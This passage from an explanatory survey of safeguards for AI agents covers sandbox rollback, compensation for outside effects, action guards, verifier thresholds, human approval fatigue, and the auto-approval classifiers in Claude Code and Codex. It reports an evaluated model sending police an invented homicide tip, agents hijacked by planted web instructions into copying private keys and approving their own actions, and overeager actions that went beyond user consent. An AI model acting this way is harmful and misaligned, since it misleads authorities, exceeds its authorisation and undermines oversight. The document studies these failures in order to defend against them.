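| Original state with the saved code diff | 0 of 5 |
| Full snapshot | 4 of 5 |

The successful agents needed only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. In the one failure, the snapshot restored the database correctly, but the agent declared the task finished without applying a remaining change it had just read about.

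Graviet and Shah designed the task to have this property, so the result doesn't indicate how often real work has it. It does show that a code diff can omit what matters most. Their finding is plausible for agents that maintain servers but less relevant to agents that mostly edit files under version control.

### Effects outside the sandbox

A snapshot restores only what is inside the sandbox. It cannot undo a sent email, which is on someone else's server, or a payment, which is in a bank's records. DeltaBox does not handle these effects. Dong and colleagues note that an agent can safely repeat a package download after a restore, but that changes to a remote database require support from the service itself.

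Restoring the sandbox can cause new damage. Suppose an agent has to bill 40 customers by email and keeps a list of the invoices it has sent. After 25 emails, it accidentally deletes a file, and the system restores a snapshot from before the first email. The deleted file is back, but the list is empty again, so the agent starts from the beginning and 25 customers get a second invoice.

A read-only probe of the "Sent" folder could prevent this, but the agent may not run one. A record of outside effects, kept somewhere that a restore doesn't touch, would be safer. Some payment services also let the customer's program attach a unique key to each request, and they ignore a second request with the same key. But the key has to survive the restore. If the agent creates it after the snapshot, the restored agent will create a different one, and the service will take the payment twice.

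### Why a refund is not a reversal

Planarian can undo some changes outside the sandbox. Calls to remote tools pass through a separate program, which rewrites each call into a form it can undo, passes it on and, once the call has succeeded, records how to undo it. The prototype supports databases. When the agent changes rows, the program saves their old values, makes the change and notes which rows it affected, in a single database transaction. To roll back, Planarian undoes the changes in reverse order and then restores the sandbox. It rejects any call that it can't undo. On 50 database tasks, snapshots and rollback together added 3% to the completion time.

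Under these rules, Planarian would not send any of the invoices. That avoids duplicates but prevents the agent from doing its job. A command inside the sandbox that contacted a mail server directly would presumably bypass the check.

Even restoring old values can go wrong if other people use the database. Suppose a shop has 12 cartridges in stock and an agent wrongly changes the number in the database to 10. A customer then buys one, which lowers it to 9. If a program restores the old value, the database will show 12 cartridges when the shop has 11. Planarian's guarantee of consistency assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime.

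Undoing an earlier action with a new one is called *compensation*. Zhai and colleagues trace the idea to 1987 database research on "sagas", long transactions divided into steps, each with its own compensating step.

A refund compensates for a purchase but doesn't fully reverse it. If an agent buys the wrong cartridge for $40 and the shop refunds it, the shop may still keep the shipping fee. Even if the user's bank balance returns to what it was, the money was missing for a few days, and if rent was due then, the refund doesn't undo the missed payment. Someone may also have packed the cartridge already, the bank statement has two new entries, and the shop still has the user's address.

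According to Zhai and colleagues, the way to reduce such costs is to change the tools. For example, a shop could hold each order for ten minutes before charging the card. If the agent noticed a mistake within that time, it could cancel the order without needing a refund.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's report, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page didn't contain one.

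Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28. The police learned of it on October 7, 81 days after the model had sent it, and called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that once they knew of the tip, they searched the website's records and found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

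Restoring a snapshot of the test browser from just before the click would have emptied the form, but the police would still have had the tip. An agent that continued from there could have sent a second one. If the snapshot had included the logs, restoring it might also have hidden the incident, because Anthropic discovered the tip by reading those logs.

Telling the police was a form of compensation, like sending a correction after a mistaken email. It was fairly easy because nobody had acted on the tip. If a detective had read it in July and questioned people on the street it named, a notice in October could not have recovered the detective's time or undone the distress to the victim's family.

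The model's instructions didn't prevent the submission either. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. A false tip doesn't delete anything or cost the sender money, so a model could easily classify it as not "destructive".

As with an order placed as a guest, WebOperator's checks would probably have allowed the click and detected the submission only after the police website had received it.

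Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An agent without a connection can't send a tip to anyone, so a snapshot of its sandbox can cover everything it changes. But the agent also can't be tested on real websites, and an agent that has to order a cartridge or answer a customer needs a connection.

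## Magentic-UI and calibrated checks: when to block, retry or ask a person

If nobody can undo an action or rehearse it safely, the agent can show it to a person first. Someone who read the false police tip before the model submitted it would probably have stopped the submission. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and a person who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them. So the system needs a rule for which actions to stop and what to do with them.

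### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI is an open-source research system from Microsoft in which a person and a team of agents work on web and file tasks together. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an "action guard" that checks each action before it runs. Developers give every type of action one of three labels:

| Label | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
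| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a language model decide whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling | Runs the action |

The language model reads the proposed action and the history, then answers only "YES" or "NO" to whether the action could be hard to undo or could affect privacy, safety or other people. Its prompt lists submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase as actions that need approval, and instructs the model to ask when unsure.

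Unlike Web-Shepherd's progress score, this guard treats "Place order" as riskier than a search. It would probably also have flagged the police form. It is less helpful with the ambiguous "Cancel" button, since the model may fail to predict what the button does.

The evaluation doesn't measure how accurate the guard is. For the benchmark runs, Mozannar and colleagues had the system approve every action automatically, so the guard couldn't stop anything. They included the guard in a safety test with 24 adversarial scenarios, such as web pages with planted instructions. No attack succeeded with the default settings, but those settings also included user approval of plans, isolated containers and a browser without saved logins. When the team disabled the safeguards, planted instructions led the agent to copy out private keys and to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. The safeguards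 were clearly useful together, but the test doesn't provide a false-pass or false-block rate for the guard alone.

The team also watched 12 people use the system for an hour. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Several wanted to approve payments, and some also mentioned emails or subscriptions. Four wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting.

### A threshold on the word "no"

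Magentic-UI's prompt fixes how cautious the judge is, and an operator can't easily adjust that level of caution. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a verifier with an adjustable threshold. The system handles recurring computer tasks, such as filing expense reports, with a program that it learns from earlier runs. This takes much less computation than having a language model plan every step, but the program can fail when the screen isn't as expected, for example when a cookie banner covers the field it is about to click.

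A vision-language model therefore checks every action that changes something, including reversible ones. It reads the task, the action's code, a comment explaining the action, the current screen and the actions taken so far. It then answers "yes" if the action should run now and "no" otherwise. The system looks at the probabilities of the 20 likeliest words for the answer and computes

p_no = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

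where spellings such as "No" and "n" also count. The verifier blocks the action if p_no reaches the threshold, which was 0.78 in the experiments. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.60 and "yes" 0.20, p_no is 0.75, so the action runs even though "no" was the likelier answer.

To choose the threshold, operators first let the verifier score actions without blocking any. They treat every action in a successful run as correct, decide what share of successful runs they are willing to interrupt, and pick the lowest threshold that stays within this limit. After a block, the system can hand the task to a general agent, revise the program or ask a person.

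Suh and colleagues tested two open models as the verifier:

| Verifier | Correct runs with at least one wrong block | Wrong actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 (70.8%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0% | 6 of 24 (25.0%) |

The first column counts runs and the second counts actions, so the two can't be compared directly. If a run has ten checked actions and errors are independent, a wrong block in 8.4% of runs means that about 0.9% of actions are wrongly blocked. The second column is imprecise because it is based on only 24 actions. The researchers obtained these actions by starting correct programs in an altered environment, for instance with a document closed.

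The models behaved very differently at the same threshold. Because p_no measures a model's confidence in a word rather than the probability that the action is wrong, each model needs its own calibration.

The calibration deliberately allows more wrong passes to reduce wrong blocks. Suh and colleagues argue that people who automate a repetitive task expect it to run without interruption, so a wrong block is worse than a wrong pass, provided that separate safeguards cover actions such as "Pay now". This seems reasonable for opening a menu, but wrongly passing a payment is usually worse than wrongly blocking one, so a single threshold for both actions will be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

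### When a question is worth its cost

The cost of a mistake can be included directly. Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, a wrong action costs L, and asking a person costs c. If the person always catches the error, the system should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose the probability p that an action causes a loss is 2%, and the cost c of asking a person is $1. If the action could lose $500, the expected loss is $10, so the system should ask. If it could lose only $5, the expected loss is 10 cents, so the system shouldn't ask. The break-even loss is c/p, or $50. Magentic-UI's labels are a rough version of this rule, with the potential loss always treated as high for uploading a file and zero for scrolling.

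A verifier's verdict changes p, the probability that an action is wrong. Suppose the verifier blocks 75% of wrong actions and 2% of right ones. If 2% of proposed actions are wrong, then about 43% of blocked actions and 0.5% of passed actions are wrong. An action that could lose $500 still has an expected loss of $2.59 after passing, so the system should ask a person anyway. A blocked action that could lose $5 has an expected loss of $2.17, which would also justify asking a person. But asking the agent for another action might cost only a few cents, so the system should try that first. Trying again is riskier for the $500 action, because a repeated mistake may get past the verifier.

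### One address, two shipments

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to facts that an agent remembers from earlier sessions. In its example, an agent stored a shipping address 60 days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can reasonably send some printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is identical in both cases, so any score based only on the memory would be the same for both.

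AMV-Guard lists the facts that an action depends on and estimates how likely each is to be wrong. It runs a check only if the result could change what the agent does by enough to justify running it. It can also decline to act, which matters when the checks are unreliable.

Suppose the address is wrong with probability 10%. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and not shipping costs $10. The best decision then depends on the loss from shipping to the wrong address:

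| Loss if the address is wrong | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Under about $31 | Ship without checking |
| About $31 to $720 | Check, and ship only if the check confirms the address |
| Over about $720 | Don't ship, and don't bother checking |

In the last row, the agent wouldn't ship the $2,000 item whatever the result of the check. Even after a confirming check, the address is still wrong with probability 1.2%, so the expected loss from shipping is $24, more than the $10 cost of not shipping. A more reliable check, such as a call to the customer, would raise the limit.

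The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with functions such as sending messages and changing phone settings. Wang and colleagues altered the environment after the agent had stored its memories, and two thirds of the actions it then proposed would have done harm.

| System | Harmful actions allowed | Average cost of checks | Cases in which the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
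| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| AMV-Static (does not adapt its checks) | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than the static version, and both let every safe original proposal run. Checking everything still allowed some harm, presumably because some checks gave wrong answers and some facts had no check. The zeros count only errors that the gate was responsible for. When mistakes in the agent's plan or its reading of the request are included, 7.0% of AMV-Guard's runs caused harm.

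Another experiment changed only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the memories the same. AMV-Guard ran checks in 0% of low-loss, 15.8% of medium-loss and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It allowed no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the loss allowed them in 64.2% of them.

The results on AppWorld were weaker. A simplified version of the gate reduced harmful actions from 18.9% to 7.9%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 35.5% to 28.0%. The agent completed slightly more tasks with the static version (30.5%), but the simplified gate's checks cost 21% less.

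### Estimating the probability and the loss

The rule depends on accurate estimates of p and L. In Wang and colleagues' data, raw confidence scores differed from actual error rates by about 32 percentage points on average, and calibration reduced this to about 8. An 8-point error is still large when the estimate of p is 2%. If p is really 10%, the break-even loss is $10 instead of $50, and the system will skip questions it should ask.

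Calibration may also fail on new tasks. In a separate test of how well AMV-Guard identifies the facts behind an action, the gate allowed harmful actions in 8.2% of cases with unfamiliar kinds of tool and 15.2% of cases with unfamiliar domains. The threshold in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* has a similar problem, because operators set it using ordinary runs but need the verifier most when something has changed.

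Losses are often harder to estimate than probabilities. AMV-Guard learned the relative losses from errors such as a wrong recipient from training data, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to set these losses by hand elsewhere. Their simulators also leave out damage to reputation and delayed effects.

The rule doesn't need an exact value for L. With p at 2% and c at $1, the system only has to judge whether a mistake would cost more than $50. It can easily tell that deleting the wrong customer's record would and that opening the wrong menu wouldn't. If the loss is close to $50, it matters little whether the system asks. A more serious problem is that whoever sets L may leave out costs to other people, such as the time a detective could have spent on the false tip.

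### People who approve by habit

The calculation so far applies only if the person catches every error. If the person catches only a share h of errors, the system should ask when p × h × L > c, and the break-even loss rises to c/(p × h).

People can refuse a very low share of the dangerous actions an agent asks them to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

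With p at 2% and c at $1, the break-even loss rises from $50 to $368 if the person catches 13.6% of errors, and to $1,000 if the person catches only 5%. In the second case, asking about the $500 action would not be worth $1. A mistake would still cost just as much, so the system would need a better check.

These figures may be too pessimistic. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic alternative works better. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use, but that alone proves little because most of the commands are probably safe.

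Other studies point to fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran without anyone reviewing them, often because users had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

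Asking people to approve fewer actions may not be enough to make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions.

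A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the system asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of excessive actions. Participants may have wanted some of the actions they approved. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome.

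The content of the prompt seems to matter more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send "report.csv", and both the file name and the recipient look fine. But several steps earlier, the agent had copied the raw invoices into that file. In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts:

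| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the improvement over the short description is large. The volunteers were probably more alert than ordinary users, who see far fewer unsafe requests.

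If the person's time is worth $60 an hour, the prompt with the summary costs 28 cents more than the short description. With p at 2%, catching the additional errors is worth the 28 cents if a mistake costs more than about $46. This calculation ignores requests that people wrongly refuse, which also became more frequent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would help people decide where to be careful.

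### Action checks in Claude Code and Codex

Released agents differ in when they ask for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code's default mode at the time asked about every action. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked only when an action would leave the sandbox, and Devin asked users to approve a plan. People seem to read plans more closely than single actions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. However, users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

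In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced modes in which a model answers most of these questions. That August, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project run without a check, while a classifier judges most other actions in two stages. The first stage outputs a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding.

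| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An action is "overeager" if it helps with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes most false blocks but increases false passes. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

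The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It can't read the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither the agent nor a malicious web page can use them to persuade it to approve an action. This also means it couldn't read the support ticket that identifies the right Anna Berg. But it can still catch such mistakes by blocking actions on targets the user never specified. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the classifier should block the cancellation. For the same reason, it would probably block the deletion of either Anna Berg's record until the user gave a customer number.

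After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person, or stops if nobody is available. This is much safer than the limits in OS-Oracle and BlackSwan, which let an action run once the attempts run out.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

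OpenAI's equivalent for Codex uses a second agent to review actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three. Manual approval would have meant asking about all 720. In a synthetic test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers could mislead it into approving commands, and that it never reviews what happens inside the sandbox.

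Asking a person is more worthwhile after the verifier has blocked an action. In the earlier example, 43% of blocked actions were wrong, so paying a dollar to ask a person who catches only 13.6% of errors is worthwhile when the loss from a wrong action exceeds about $17. For actions that passed the verifier, asking the same person is worthwhile only when the loss exceeds about $1,400.
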